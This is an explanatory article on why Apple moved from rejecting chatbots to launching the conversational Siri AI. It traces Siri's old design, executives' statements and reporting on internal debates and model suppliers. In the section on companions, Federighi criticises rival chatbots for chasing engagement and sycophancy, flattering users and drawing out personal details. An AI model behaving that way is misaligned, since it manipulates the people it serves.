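# Why Apple went from rejecting chatbots to building one into Siri

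## Siri, chatbots and the question of Apple's change of course

Siri, the voice assistant built into Apple's devices, arrived on the iPhone in 2011. For most of the time since, people have used it for short tasks such as setting an alarm, calling someone or checking the weather. ChatGPT, which the AI company OpenAI launched in November 2022, got people used to a program that will discuss almost anything for as long as they want. In June 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said that building a chatbot had never been the company's goal. Fifteen months later Apple released a rebuilt Siri that holds conversations and saves them in an app. Some Apple watchers called that a reversal, which Apple denies. They disagree partly about what happened and partly about what "chatbot" means.

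### How the older Siri handled a request

The older Siri sorted requests into categories. *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant* (Chen, Sagar and colleagues, 2019) gives a first-hand description of the steps, since all eight authors worked at Apple. A component called the Domain Chooser assigns the text of what the user said to one of more than 60 domains, such as weather, payments, music or phone calls. A parser then labels each word. *Noise Robust Named Entity Understanding for Voice Assistants* (2020), which covers an assistant of similar design, gives the example "What's the score of yesterday's Warriors game?", where the parser tags "score" as a sports statistic and "game" as a sports event. In Siri, a last step turns the domain and the labels into an intent, a structured statement of the task, and passes it to the software that carries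 out the task.

When someone says, "Send a message to Amy saying I'll be late," the Domain Chooser classifies the request as messaging, and the parser identifies Amy as the recipient and "I'll be late" as the content. Apple's *Siri*, a guide for app designers, describes the remaining steps. Siri and the messaging app work out what the request means, and if the user has several contacts named Amy, Siri asks which one. The app may then ask the user to confirm, which Apple requires for tasks with a financial impact. Finally, the app sends the message and reports back. Siri's question about Amy is closer to a request to fill in a blank on a form than to conversation.

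What Siri could do depended on Apple's list of tasks. If an app offered something the list lacked, such as ordering a meal, its developer could define a custom task, but Siri responded only if the user said a set phrase exactly. Expanding the built-in list also took labour. The Domain Chooser learned from about 870,000 example requests, and Chen and colleagues describe a constant need for more, each of which a person had to label. It misclassified "Spell volume", for example, when similar requests in the data included both "Increase volume" (a settings request) and "Spell climate" (a dictionary request). The system could not handle some requests even in principle. Chen and colleagues give the example of booking a hotel on Mars, but add that requests outside every domain are common in commercial assistants.

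Former employees gave The New York Times a similar account. MacStories' *The New York Times Declares that Voice Assistants Have Lost* quotes the newspaper's description of Siri and its competitors as "command-and-control systems" with a finite list of requests. It also quotes former Apple engineer John Burkey's recollection that new capabilities took weeks to add. MacStories notes that Burkey left Apple in 2016 after less than two years, so he was recalling an early Siri. The engineers' 2019 paper supports the description of a finite list but doesn't say how long new capabilities took to add.

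The Computer History Museum, which interviewed Siri's founders in 2013, describes Siri as an assistant designed to get things done, and far less fluent in small talk than a modern chatbot.

### The same request in a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its replies using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, rather than matching requests to a list of tasks. The model takes in the whole conversation so far, works out a likely next piece of text, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete. Given "Send a message to Amy saying I'll be late", it drafts a message to Amy. If the user replies "less curt, and blame the train", it can revise the draft because the request and the first version are still part of its input. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it highlighted that the dialogue format let the chatbot answer follow-up questions. The older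 Siri would probably have failed to handle "less curt", since the words neither name a task nor supply a detail that a task needs.

However, a language model by itself can write a message to Amy but can't send it. Sending it requires a connection to a messaging app and a way to tell which Amy the user means, both of which the older Siri had. When a chatbot fails, it may give a fluent but false answer, whereas the older Siri tended to apologise or perform the wrong task.

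A company can combine a chatbot with an assistant that carries out tasks, and Apple says it has now done so. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, the rebuilt version, it gave an example that starts with a text message about a potluck with friends. The user brainstorms with Siri about what to bring, as one would with a chatbot, then adds a recipe to the Notes app, which is the kind of task the older Siri was designed for.

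### Four things that "chatbot" can mean

People who argue about whether Siri has become a chatbot often have different features in mind. One is free-form conversation, in which the user can say anything, in any wording, and the assistant composes a reply. Another is memory across turns, which lets the assistant understand a follow-up such as "less curt".

A saved history is something else again. The user closes the device, comes back a week later and finds the exchange still there. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, thought its absence one of the most maddening things about the older Siri. In Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* he complained that "you can never refer back to previous interactions", whereas he went back to old ChatGPT conversations almost every day. (A history that the user can read differs from a program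 that draws on past chats to learn about the user. A product can offer either without the other.)

Lastly, "chatbot" can mean a separate app or website where people go to talk to the program. ChatGPT began as one. The older Siri had no such app or website and appeared on top of whatever the user was doing.

An assistant can have some of these features without the others. It could converse freely and follow the thread while keeping no record and having no app. Apple apparently considered something close to this. According to MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from January 2026, Apple was testing the new Siri as a standalone app but planned to offer it only as a built-in part of its systems. That version would have been a chatbot by the test of free-form conversation but not by the test of a separate place. In 2025 Federighi objected to sending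 users "off into some chat experience", which is mostly an objection to the separate place. If that was all he meant, a Siri that converses wherever the user is working breaks no promise, but it clearly does if he meant that Apple had no interest in open-ended conversation.

### What Apple announced in 2024

Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence on 10 June as a set of generative AI features across its operating systems. Writing Tools would rewrite, proofread or summarise text almost anywhere the user typed. Other features condensed long notifications, transcribed phone calls, made images and custom emoji, and found photographs from a description. Many of the models ran on the device. Requests that needed more computing power went to Apple servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple said that the system never retains the data and that outside experts can inspect its code.

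Apple described two modest improvements to Siri: users would be able to type to it as well as speak, and it would "maintain context from one request to the next". Apple also planned a much larger change, a personalised Siri that would read what was on the screen, take hundreds of new actions inside apps and draw on the user's own information. If a user asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", it would find the flight details on the device and check them against live tracking. This extended Siri's existing design as an assistant that runs errands. Users would still ask for a particular thing and get it, but they could ask for many more things and word their requests more loosely.

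Apple turned to OpenAI for open-ended questions. Siri could offer to send a question to ChatGPT, along with any document or photo needed to answer it. It asked the user's permission before sending anything, then presented the answer itself. When the option became available that December, Apple (2024) said that users could choose whether to turn it on and did not need a ChatGPT account. For people without an account, it said, OpenAI would not store their requests or train its models on them, and Apple's system would hide their internet addresses. OpenAI's data policies applied to anyone who connected an account. ChatGPT could also write text and create images within Writing Tools.

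In 2024, Apple was already willing to show iPhone users a chatbot's answers, provided that another company made the chatbot and the user agreed to consult it. The Siri announced that year had some memory across turns and relied on ChatGPT for its most open-ended answers, but Apple announced neither a saved history of Siri conversations nor a Siri app. Siri AI, as Apple described it two years later, has all four features: back-and-forth conversation, follow-up questions to almost any response, a history that syncs between devices, and an app in which to start or resume a chat.

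### From ChatGPT to Siri AI

- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT as a free research preview.
- 10 June 2024: Apple announces Apple Intelligence, including the personalised Siri and the ChatGPT option.
- Late October 2024: The first Apple Intelligence features become generally available, as SiliconANGLE's *Apple brings ChatGPT integration to iPhone, iPad and Mac* (2024) records.
- 11 December 2024: Apple adds ChatGPT to Siri and Writing Tools. The personalised Siri is still due "in the months to come".
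- June 2025: Apple confirms, in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, that the personalised Siri will not arrive until 2026.
- June 2025: In the same round of interviews, Federighi says that Apple never set out to build a chatbot.
- 21 January 2026: Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reports that Apple will turn Siri into a chatbot, code-named Campos, in that autumn's iOS 27. The personalised Siri, with the old interface, is to come first, in iOS 26.4.
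- May 2026: Apple agrees to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the late Siri.
- 8 June 2026: Apple announces Siri AI and the Siri app.
- 14 September 2026: Apple (2026) begins releasing Siri AI with iOS 27. It is a beta and, as Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* notes, in English only at first.

### Explanations to test

The simplest explanation, which MacRumors gives in its summary of the Bloomberg report, is that the popularity of chatbots forced Apple's executives to reconsider. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the timing. When Federighi rejected the idea of building a chatbot in June 2025, ChatGPT was already two and a half years old, and Apple had been offering it inside Siri for six months.

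A more defensive version of this explanation holds that rivals threatened the iPhone itself. Apple would have had to fear that customers might buy other phones to get a better assistant, or that an AI company might come between Apple and its users. The popularity of chatbots alone need not have worried Apple, since people can use ChatGPT on an iPhone, and Apple had made that easier. Sales figures and rivals' products are therefore better evidence of such a threat than the number of chatbot users.

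Perhaps Apple changed course because its earlier plan for Siri had failed. MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025) reports that Federighi attributed the delay of the personalised Siri to quality problems and said Apple was moving Siri to a newer underlying architecture. The replacement also took longer than expected, according to Apple's own account in Christoffel's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (2026). A company that has to rebuild its assistant anyway may be able to add conversation with little extra work. The chatbot would then be something of a by-product, which would explain a change between mid-2025 and early 2026 better than the popularity of chatbots does.

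Apple may also have wanted a conversational Siri for some time but lacked a good enough model. The evidence is that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the ones behind Siri AI, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). If so, Federighi's 2025 remarks presented a technical limitation as a deliberate choice. But access to better models explains only how Apple could build a chatbot, so its motive for building one still needs a separate explanation.

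The people in charge changed as well. By June 2026 Mike Rockwell was running Siri and Amar Subramanya was leading AI, and Stuff reports that both joined Federighi at the event where Apple explained the new design. John Ternus has since become chief executive. *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) describes him reportedly pressing Federighi for a more ambitious AI plan, but that account dates from November 2026, after Siri AI had shipped, so it cannot show why Apple chose to build it. Any explanation based on personnel changes also has to account for Federighi, who gave the best-known rejection of chatbots and was still head of software when Apple announced the Siri app.

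When Apple's executives presented Siri AI, they insisted that the company's strategy had never changed, in remarks reported in Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026). They said that Siri remains a tool built into the system and that the app exists because people wanted a way back to past chats. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all* reports the same defence at greater length, though the words "after all" in its headline imply that Apple did change course. The defence accounts for the saved history and the separate app, but it explains less about free-form conversation, which Apple had largely left to ChatGPT in 2024.

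## What Apple's executives said in public

Apple's executives began taking questions about ChatGPT within six months of its launch. In May 2023 Tim Cook, then the chief executive, told investors that AI's potential was "very interesting" but that a "number of issues" needed sorting out, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Responds to Rise of ChatGPT* (2023). He then pointed to AI that Apple already sold, such as watch features that detect a fall or a car crash. A month later he said on television that he used ChatGPT and was excited about it, adding that "it's something that we're looking at closely" (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder quotes him as saying that Apple was building AI into its products but "people don't necessarily think of it as AI".

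Cook's last remark was close to the argument his colleagues made over the next two years, though he wasn't rejecting chatbots. They said that people would rather have AI inside the features they already use, that going to a chatbot is a worse way to get something done, and that Apple could offer ChatGPT to anyone who wanted a chatbot.

### AI inside the features people already use

Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, made the case most fully in June 2025, in interviews that were partly about why the personalised Siri was late. Joswiak told Tom's Guide that Apple Intelligence "isn't a destination for us" and that its purpose was "making all the things you do every day better". In *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025), an interview by the Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern, he said that people sometimes use Apple's AI without realising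 it, and that this was the goal. (A transcript attributes those remarks to Federighi, but AppleInsider, which reported on the video, credits Joswiak.) He also told EFTM, a technology site, that users sometimes neither know nor care that a feature uses generative AI.

Live Translation, one of that year's new features, shows the appeal of this. When a message arrives in a language the user doesn't speak, Messages offers to translate it, so the user doesn't have to open another app or write a prompt. It's hard to see how a chatbot would improve on that.

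But the argument works best for tasks that Apple has foreseen. Someone at Apple had to decide that Messages needed translation and then build it, whereas a chatbot will at least attempt a request that nobody planned for. Stern offered herself as a counterexample, saying she wasn't a big user of Apple Intelligence and was using a lot of competitors' products. Joswiak replied that he "certainly" used Apple's features every day. His ideal of unnoticed AI also makes the claim about preferences hard to check, because people who don't know that a feature uses AI can't say whether they prefer it to a chatbot.

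Michael Tsai, a Mac developer who collects and comments on Apple news, thought the executives were answering a complaint that nobody had made. He wrote in *Apple's Spin on AI and iPadOS Multitasking* (2025) that he had never heard anyone wish for an Apple chatbot. He thought Apple's strategy mostly made sense but that Apple was carrying it out badly, with some features late and others worse than the competition's. A writer he quotes in a later update agreed that users weren't asking for a chatbot, but pointed out that plenty of other people, including venture capitalists and Wall Street, did fault Apple for not having one. These are two commentators' impressions, but they suggest that in mid-2025 Apple may have felt more pressure for a chatbot from investors than from customers.

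### Going off to a chatbot

Federighi objected mainly to making users leave what they were doing to use a chatbot. In *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025), an article for TechRadar, he says that Apple wanted AI that "meets you where you are", so that users weren't "going off to some chat experience in order to get things done". To proofread a document with a separate chatbot, for example, a user has to copy the text, paste it into the chatbot, explain what they want and copy the result back. A tool inside the document already has the text and can change it.

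In 2024 he had given two further reasons. One was that chatbots lacked personal knowledge of their users. In an October interview with Stern, covered by 9to5Mac's *Why the Apple Intelligence delays?*, he said that Apple hadn't asked itself how to build "another chatbot bolted on the side", and that most chatbot work had gone into products "that don't know you at all". He said the real power for Apple's customers would come from AI that understood them, which made privacy essential.

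The other reason was reliability. At a talk during Apple's June 2024 developer conference, Federighi said of the company's models, "We're not taking this teenager and telling it to go fly an airplane." Mashable's *Why 'Apple Intelligence' isn't a chatbot* (2024) took this as a hint that Apple found chatbots too open-ended and thought they exposed too many weaknesses. John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, added that the company had designed its features not to "surface the worse behavior of these models". The German technology publication heise notes that Apple hired the moderator, the YouTuber Justine Ezarik, and that she asked no uncomfortable questions.

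Some tasks start in a chatbot, so the objection that using one means leaving what you're doing doesn't apply to them. For someone wondering whether to change jobs, for example, the conversation is the task. Federighi more or less conceded this in 2025, when he told Ulanoff and Tom's Guide that a lot of people found chatbots a powerful way to gather their thoughts and brainstorm. He also called using one as a therapist "a reasonable thing to do".

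His other two reasons, that chatbots didn't know the user and weren't reliable, had also weakened by then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that people consulted ChatGPT on life decisions because it had context on the people in their lives and what they had discussed. Avoiding chatbots had not spared Apple the reliability problem either, because Siri was also open-ended. When Federighi explained to Stern why the personalised version had failed to meet Apple's standards, he said that results had suffered once users "got off the beaten path", and that "with Siri it's open-ended what you might ask it to do".

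In iOS 26, which it previewed that same week, Apple also gave users a way to prompt one of its language models directly, through a new action in Shortcuts, its automation app. AppleInsider tried it and found that it worked like a chatbot "at least sometimes". An automation tool is far from a chatbot for everyone, but the action suggests that Apple had no objection in principle to people typing whatever they liked to its models.

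### Leaving the chatbot to OpenAI

Apple's reason for bringing in ChatGPT was at first practical. In Fast Company's *Apple's top software engineer on AI*, published the day after Apple announced the partnership in June 2024, Federighi said OpenAI's GPT-4o was then the best model for broad knowledge of the world. Apple might later let people add other models, so a doctor could use a medical model or a lawyer one refined for legal work. AppleInsider reported that Apple was also open to Google's Gemini. Giannandrea compared the arrangement to how Safari, Apple's web browser, handles search engines.

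By 2025 this had become an argument for not building a chatbot at all. Joswiak told Stern that Apple had decided to "give you access to one through ChatGPT" because it thought ChatGPT was the best. Federighi then made a comparison with the internet, saying nobody had complained that Apple lacked its own Amazon, web search or cat videos. He said Siri might become indispensable for some things, and that it wasn't a problem if people used something else for others.

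The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because Amazon never did Siri's job. ChatGPT answers questions asked in ordinary language, as Siri is supposed to, and users who learn that Siri hands the harder ones to ChatGPT may start going there first. This worry appeared early, in a comment that Willison (2024) posted on his blog the day after the announcement. According to the comment, knowledge of the world is "what consumers expect when they use AI", and asking an AI for it might one day replace a Google search as people's starting point. The comment was still a defence of Apple's choice, on the grounds that such answers are prone to error and that keeping them behind "a very clear gate" protected the brand and hedged Apple's bets.

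Giannandrea's comparison with search engines is more convincing, since Apple makes a lot of money from a search engine it doesn't own. According to Evans (2024), in *Apple intelligence and AI maximalism*, Google pays Apple $20 billion a year to be the default. OpenAI apparently paid Apple nothing for distribution and covered the cost of running the models itself, hoping to sell subscriptions. Evans thought Apple was treating OpenAI as "an interchangeable plug-in". On that view, Apple could leave the chatbot to others as long as it controlled which one people reached, but it would have more to fear if people stopped going through Siri.

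Apple's reason for relying on ChatGPT, that it was better, would also no longer apply once Apple had a comparable model. Federighi told Stern in June 2025 that Apple's larger server model was "GPT-4o class in many regards", but in the same answer he said that the goal was "not to create another chatbot". If he was right about the model, Apple had something close to what it had gone to OpenAI for and was choosing to use it differently. But his claim covered only "many regards", so Apple's model may have fallen short in others, possibly including broad knowledge.

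### What Federighi left open in 2025

Later retellings made Federighi sound more categorical than he was. In Ulanoff's account, Federighi says that Apple Intelligence "wasn't about just building a chatbot", and that a chatbot "was never the goal, and it remains not our primary goal". The words "just" and "primary" allow for a chatbot as a lesser project. A year later, Tom's Guide quoted the same interview without the "just", as "this wasn't about us building a chatbot".

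He hedged again on whether chatbots as brainstorming partners were the most important thing for Apple to develop. "Time will tell where we go there," he said, adding that they weren't the main thing Apple had set out to do "at this time". He was blunter with Stern, saying Apple had been "100% not thinking" of a chatbot when it marketed Apple Intelligence, but that remark covered only a campaign that had already run. When she asked whether the next Siri would be a "more interactive AI companion", he declined to discuss future plans.

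In June 2025, Apple's declared policy was that a chatbot was not a priority. The interviews are good evidence of that policy and of the reasons Apple was willing to give for it, but much weaker evidence of its motives. Federighi brought up chatbots himself while explaining why the promised Siri features were missing, so it suited him if the public had been expecting the wrong product. Apple would have given the same answers whether it thought chatbots were a mistake or couldn't yet build a good one. Federighi also refused to talk about what was coming, so Apple may already have started work on a chatbot even though the interviews contained no hint of one.

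### "Not a separate chatbot"

At the June 2026 keynote where Apple announced Siri AI, Federighi still set the company apart from its rivals, saying that some of them were "seemingly pursuing AI for the sake of AI" (MacRumors, *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'*, 2026). At a press session afterwards, someone asked him directly about the remarks he and Joswiak had made to Stern.

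According to 9to5Mac, he said Apple sees Siri as a conversational tool that people use in the moment, "not as a separate chatbot", by which he meant an unintegrated place where people go to "chit-chat". Siri can see what is on the screen and work inside the document that someone is editing. The app is there because people want to get back to an earlier chat, to continue it or look something up. Apple "did go back and forth" on the best way to let them do that, he said, but on an iPhone the most natural way to find an earlier chat is through an app on the home screen.

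Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri, demonstrated how Siri's features work together. He asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri gathered the answers from separate text messages. He asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri looked that up. Then he swiped down on the reply to continue the conversation in the Siri app. In *Apple says the new Siri is not a separate chatbot* (2026), the editor of Stuff, who tried an early version, also found Siri "deeply integrated", though with some limitations.

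Federighi's answer depends heavily on the word "separate". His 2025 phrase, "a bolted-on chatbot on the side", could still be heard as an objection to chatbots. By 2026, he objected only to bolting one on. He also understates the app's role a little, since Apple invites people to start new chats there as well as return to old ones. Joswiak's 2025 assurance that "there's no app called Apple Intelligence" is still literally true, because the app is called Siri.

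Journalists who compared the two sets of remarks mostly saw a change. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App* refers to an "apparent about-face", and 9to5Mac asked its readers what they thought of Apple's "change in strategy". Fortune (2026) noted that a stand-alone Siri app competes more directly with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. But all of them relied on the same public statements and had no special knowledge of how Apple reached its decision.

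Federighi insisted that Siri uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Rockwell distinguished Siri from an agent, a program that runs in a loop, taking in information, making decisions and acting on them. He said Siri was "primarily request based today", though its architecture would let Apple extend it. The word "today" probably leaves Apple room to change course, as "at this time" did in 2025. According to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026), Federighi thought it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks, but said that "we're all building on agentic architectures at this point".

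### Usefulness, engagement and companions

Apple has been much more consistent in saying that Siri isn't meant to be anyone's friend. In the week of the 2026 announcement, Federighi and Joswiak talked to the journalist Laurie Segall for her podcast, *Mostly Human*. She asked whether people could make an AI boyfriend or girlfriend out of the new Siri. Federighi said absolutely not, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi*. He argued that many existing chatbots were "really focused on engagement" and on sycophancy, meaning they flatter people and agree with them too readily. He said they might encourage users to reveal things about themselves and then use that to establish a connection. Apple had designed Siri to tell such users that it was there to help them get things done and learn about the world. He added that Siri was "100 percent not into" being treated as a romantic partner.

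Joswiak's remarks were consistent with the 2025 interviews. He didn't want people to have to become "prompt experts", and he wanted the technology to disappear into the product. *Apple Says Siri Won't Become an AI Companion* (Levytam, 2026) summarizes the pair's position as putting utility ahead of endless engagement or companionship.

Their earlier remarks were similar but less firm. In October 2024 Federighi told Stern that there would be no single moment when Siri became a "sentient pal". In 2025 he was mild about people who used chatbots as therapists, saying only that Apple had other priorities. By 2026 he was describing a refusal that Apple had designed into the product.

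This position is easier for Apple to take than for some of its competitors. Apple makes much of its money by selling devices, so it has less to gain from long conversations than a company that shows advertisements during them. Rockwell promised that Siri would not use what it knows about people to show them ads. The position also suits the public mood, because an assistant that promises only to be helpful is easy to sell to people who are worried about AI. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak talk Siri AI and more* reports that Federighi, in the same podcast, sympathised with people who find AI's progress unsettling. He said that the Industrial Revolution displaced a lot of workers over some 80 years and that this change was happening faster. He added that his own engineers were asking whether their skills would still be useful.

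The product is slightly at odds with this stance. The Apple Watch can suggest continuing a recent Siri conversation without the user asking, and people with newer devices can adjust how expressive Siri's voice is. The suggestion mildly encourages engagement, though neither feature makes Siri a companion. Federighi was describing how Apple intended Siri to behave, and only tests of the released version can show whether it behaves that way.

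### Where Apple moved

The executives told reporters in June 2026 that Apple's focus had not changed. Whether that is true depends on which of the four meanings of "chatbot" is used.

| Meaning of "chatbot" | Position in June 2025 | Position in June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form conversation | Useful to many people, but not the main thing for Apple to build; available through ChatGPT | A central feature of Siri, on almost any topic | Large |
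| Memory across turns | Already improved in Siri | Follow-up questions to almost any response | Same direction, taken further |
| Saved history | Neither promised nor ruled out | Necessary, because people want to return to past chats | New commitment |
| Separate place | No app, no "destination" | A Siri app, presented as an extension of the system | Large in practice, smaller in words |

Apple's position changed most on whether Siri should hold conversations, although the argument over the app has drawn more attention. The clearest example is brainstorming, which Federighi cited in 2025 as something chatbots did well and Apple had not set out to do. A year later, Apple was advertising Siri AI by showing a user brainstorming what to bring to a potluck. Users' need to return to past chats can't explain this change, because that need arises only once Apple has decided that Siri should chat.

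Apple has kept its word on integration, and Siri AI arguably fits the argument Federighi and Joswiak made in 2025 better than the features they were defending. A user can ask Siri for a draft almost anywhere they type and then describe the changes they want, so they can converse with a language model without leaving the app they're using. In Mail and Messages, Siri can also imitate how the user usually writes to a particular person, such as short bullet points for a manager.

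The claim that Apple's focus never changed is therefore fair if "focus" means building AI into the system, but the company's position on open-ended conversation did change.

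## What reporters' sources said about the decision

Much of what the public knows about how Apple came to build a chatbot comes from anonymous sources, most of whom spoke to Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg. Other sites summarise his stories within hours, so a claim that appears on five websites may still come from the same few people. Macworld and the Financial Times have added a few details from their own reporting, which count for more than another summary of Gurman's.

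### Doubters and advocates

In May 2025 Gurman and Drake Bennett published an article in Bloomberg Businessweek about why Apple had fallen behind in AI. Their sources described John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google in 2018 to run AI, as a sceptic. According to *Why Apple Still Can't Catch Up in AI* (2025), iClarified's summary of the article, Giannandrea had argued inside the company that consumers generally distrusted generative AI such as ChatGPT and often asked to switch it off. Tsai (2025), in *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI*, adds that Giannandrea still didn't think consumers wanted chatbots.

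Mehta (2025), in *Ex-Siri head reportedly wanted Apple to choose Google's Gemini over ChatGPT*, writes that Giannandrea pushed for Gemini when Apple was choosing a chatbot to connect to Siri in 2024. He thought ChatGPT lacked staying power and didn't trust OpenAI with sensitive personal data. He lost the argument to Apple's corporate development team, according to Tsai.

If Giannandrea was relying on requests to switch AI off, he had a poor measure of demand, because users have to ask Apple to remove a feature but can download a chatbot themselves.

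MacDailyNews' *How Apple missed and still hasn't cracked AI* (2025), which reprints long passages of the Businessweek article, quotes several colleagues who described Federighi as reluctant to invest heavily in AI. They said he didn't see it as a core capability for computers or phones and didn't want to take resources away from the yearly updates to Apple's operating systems. In public, a month later, he talked about design and about sparing people a detour through a chatbot. Both objections may have been sincere. But if his main concern was cost, he could drop his opposition once Apple found a cheaper way to get a good model, such as renting one.

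Others in the company disagreed. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, had told colleagues that Apple's position at the top of the industry was at risk. Mike Rockwell, who had just taken over Siri, had proposed in 2015 that it become an always-on "life co-pilot". Some executives wanted to turn Siri into a true competitor to ChatGPT, and Apple was already testing a chatbot version. According to iClarified, it had improved a great deal in six months, and some executives thought it was on par with recent versions of ChatGPT. They were discussing whether to let it gather information from the web.

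This article came out about three weeks before Federighi told interviewers that a chatbot had never been the goal. If its sources were right, Apple was already testing a chatbot when he said so, and some of his fellow executives wanted to offer it to customers. His hedged wording didn't rule this out. Apple's leaders seem to have been arguing about chatbots before the public rejection, and Federighi was giving the position that held at the time. The usual story, in which Apple rejected chatbots in June and changed its mind by January, therefore seems too simple.

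The claim that Apple's chatbot matched ChatGPT is harder to believe. According to the same article, internal data showed that Apple's technology was years behind its competitors', and the executives who rated the chatbot so highly were the ones who wanted to release it. Six weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Apple was asking those competitors for their models.

By August, Federighi sounded more ambitious in private than he had in interviews less than two months earlier, when he mostly explained why the personalised Siri was late. Tim Cook gathered staff at Apple's headquarters and told them that AI was as big as the internet or bigger, according to people aware of the meeting, whose account Tsai quotes. Federighi told them that the Siri rebuild had gone well enough for Apple to deliver "a much bigger upgrade than we envisioned". He was promising more than the personalised Siri, though neither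 he nor Cook mentions a chatbot in the quoted remarks.

### An answer engine and two test apps

The first detailed report of a more ambitious plan came in September. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025), which carries the opening of Bloomberg's story, describes a system called World Knowledge Answers that would search the web and write a summary with citations, much as ChatGPT and the AI search company Perplexity do. Some executives called it an "answer engine". Apple planned to build it into Siri in spring 2026 and had discussed adding it later to Safari and to Spotlight, the search feature on the iPhone home screen.

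A team called Answers, Knowledge and Information was working on features of this kind. Ke Yang had run it for only a few weeks when he left for Meta in October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple's Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025).

An answer engine can reply to a question without holding a conversation or keeping a record of one, so it isn't quite a chatbot. But Apple had handed general questions about the world to ChatGPT in 2024, and on this account it had decided by September 2025 to answer them itself, whatever it thought about chatbots.

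Later that month Gurman reported that Apple's AI division had built an iPhone app resembling ChatGPT, code-named Veritas. Employees used it to quickly try out new Siri features, such as searching their songs and emails or editing photos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Builds a ChatGPT-Like App to Help Test the Revamped Siri* (2025). Engadget's *Apple reportedly made a ChatGPT-clone to test Siri's new capabilities* quotes Bloomberg as saying that Apple also wanted to "gather feedback on whether the chatbot format has value", which suggests that the app was more than a testing tool. An internal chat app alone wouldn't suggest plans for a product, because a chat window is a convenient way to test a language model.

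Apple hadn't ruled chatbots out when it asked its employees this, and it probably hadn't decided to build one either. Sixteen weeks later, Gurman described a chatbot with a code name, a list of features and a release date. If both stories were accurate, Apple decided to build it in the autumn of 2025 or around the turn of the year, though it had been considering the option since at least the spring.

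Apple had no plans to release Veritas itself. Oreskovic (2025), in *Apple finally has an AI chatbot but you can't use it*, notes that Gurman, besides reporting on the chatbot, called this a mistake and urged Apple to offer the chatbot as a separate app, partly because the Siri name had "baggage".

Macworld found another internal assistant, called Enchanté. Apple gave it to employees in November 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026). It looks like ChatGPT's Mac app, runs Claude and Gemini as well as Apple's own models, and helps with ideas, software development, proofreading and general questions. 9to5Mac adds that employees can upload files to it and that every department uses it, including the company's leadership. An internal memo describes it as both a test platform and a help with everyday work. A second app, Enterprise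 Assistant, answers questions about company policies, such as those on health insurance and holidays.

Enchanté is weak evidence of what Apple planned for customers, since many companies give their staff tools they would never sell, but it does show how Apple's employees liked to work. By Apple's public argument, a tool inside the document should be better for proofreading than a separate chatbot. Apple had such a tool but still gave its employees the separate chatbot.

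### Choosing a model supplier

Meanwhile Apple was looking for a better model than its own. On 30 June 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple had talked to Anthropic and OpenAI about using their language models for a new version of Siri. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) says that Apple asked both companies to train versions that could run on its own cloud servers for testing. At that stage Apple was leaning towards Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple reportedly considering using tech from OpenAI or Anthropic* (2025). Investors seem to have liked the idea, as Apple's shares had been down earlier in the day but closed 2% higher, according to Reuters' *Apple weighs using Anthropic or OpenAI to power Siri in major reversal* (2025).

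In the end Apple chose Google. 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*, a summary of Gurman's November reports, says that price, rather than model quality, was the deciding factor against Anthropic. Apple was to pay Google about $1 billion a year. Anthropic would have cost $1.5 billion, according to APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, a repost of a CNET article that also relies on Bloomberg.

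*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple so that OpenAI could pursue its own devices.

Gurman's sources also said that Google's custom model would have 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 150 billion in Apple's existing server model. Google's model would summarise information and plan how to carry out complex requests, while Apple's own models would still handle some of Siri's other tasks. Apple was working on its own trillion-parameter model and hoped to replace Gemini with it.

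Apple and Google announced a partnership in January 2026 without disclosing financial terms, so the $1 billion figure still depends on Bloomberg's sources. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* notes that the Financial Times described the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. Apple may therefore have been paying for computing power as well as access to a model, in which case the figure is a poor guide to what the model alone was worth to Apple.

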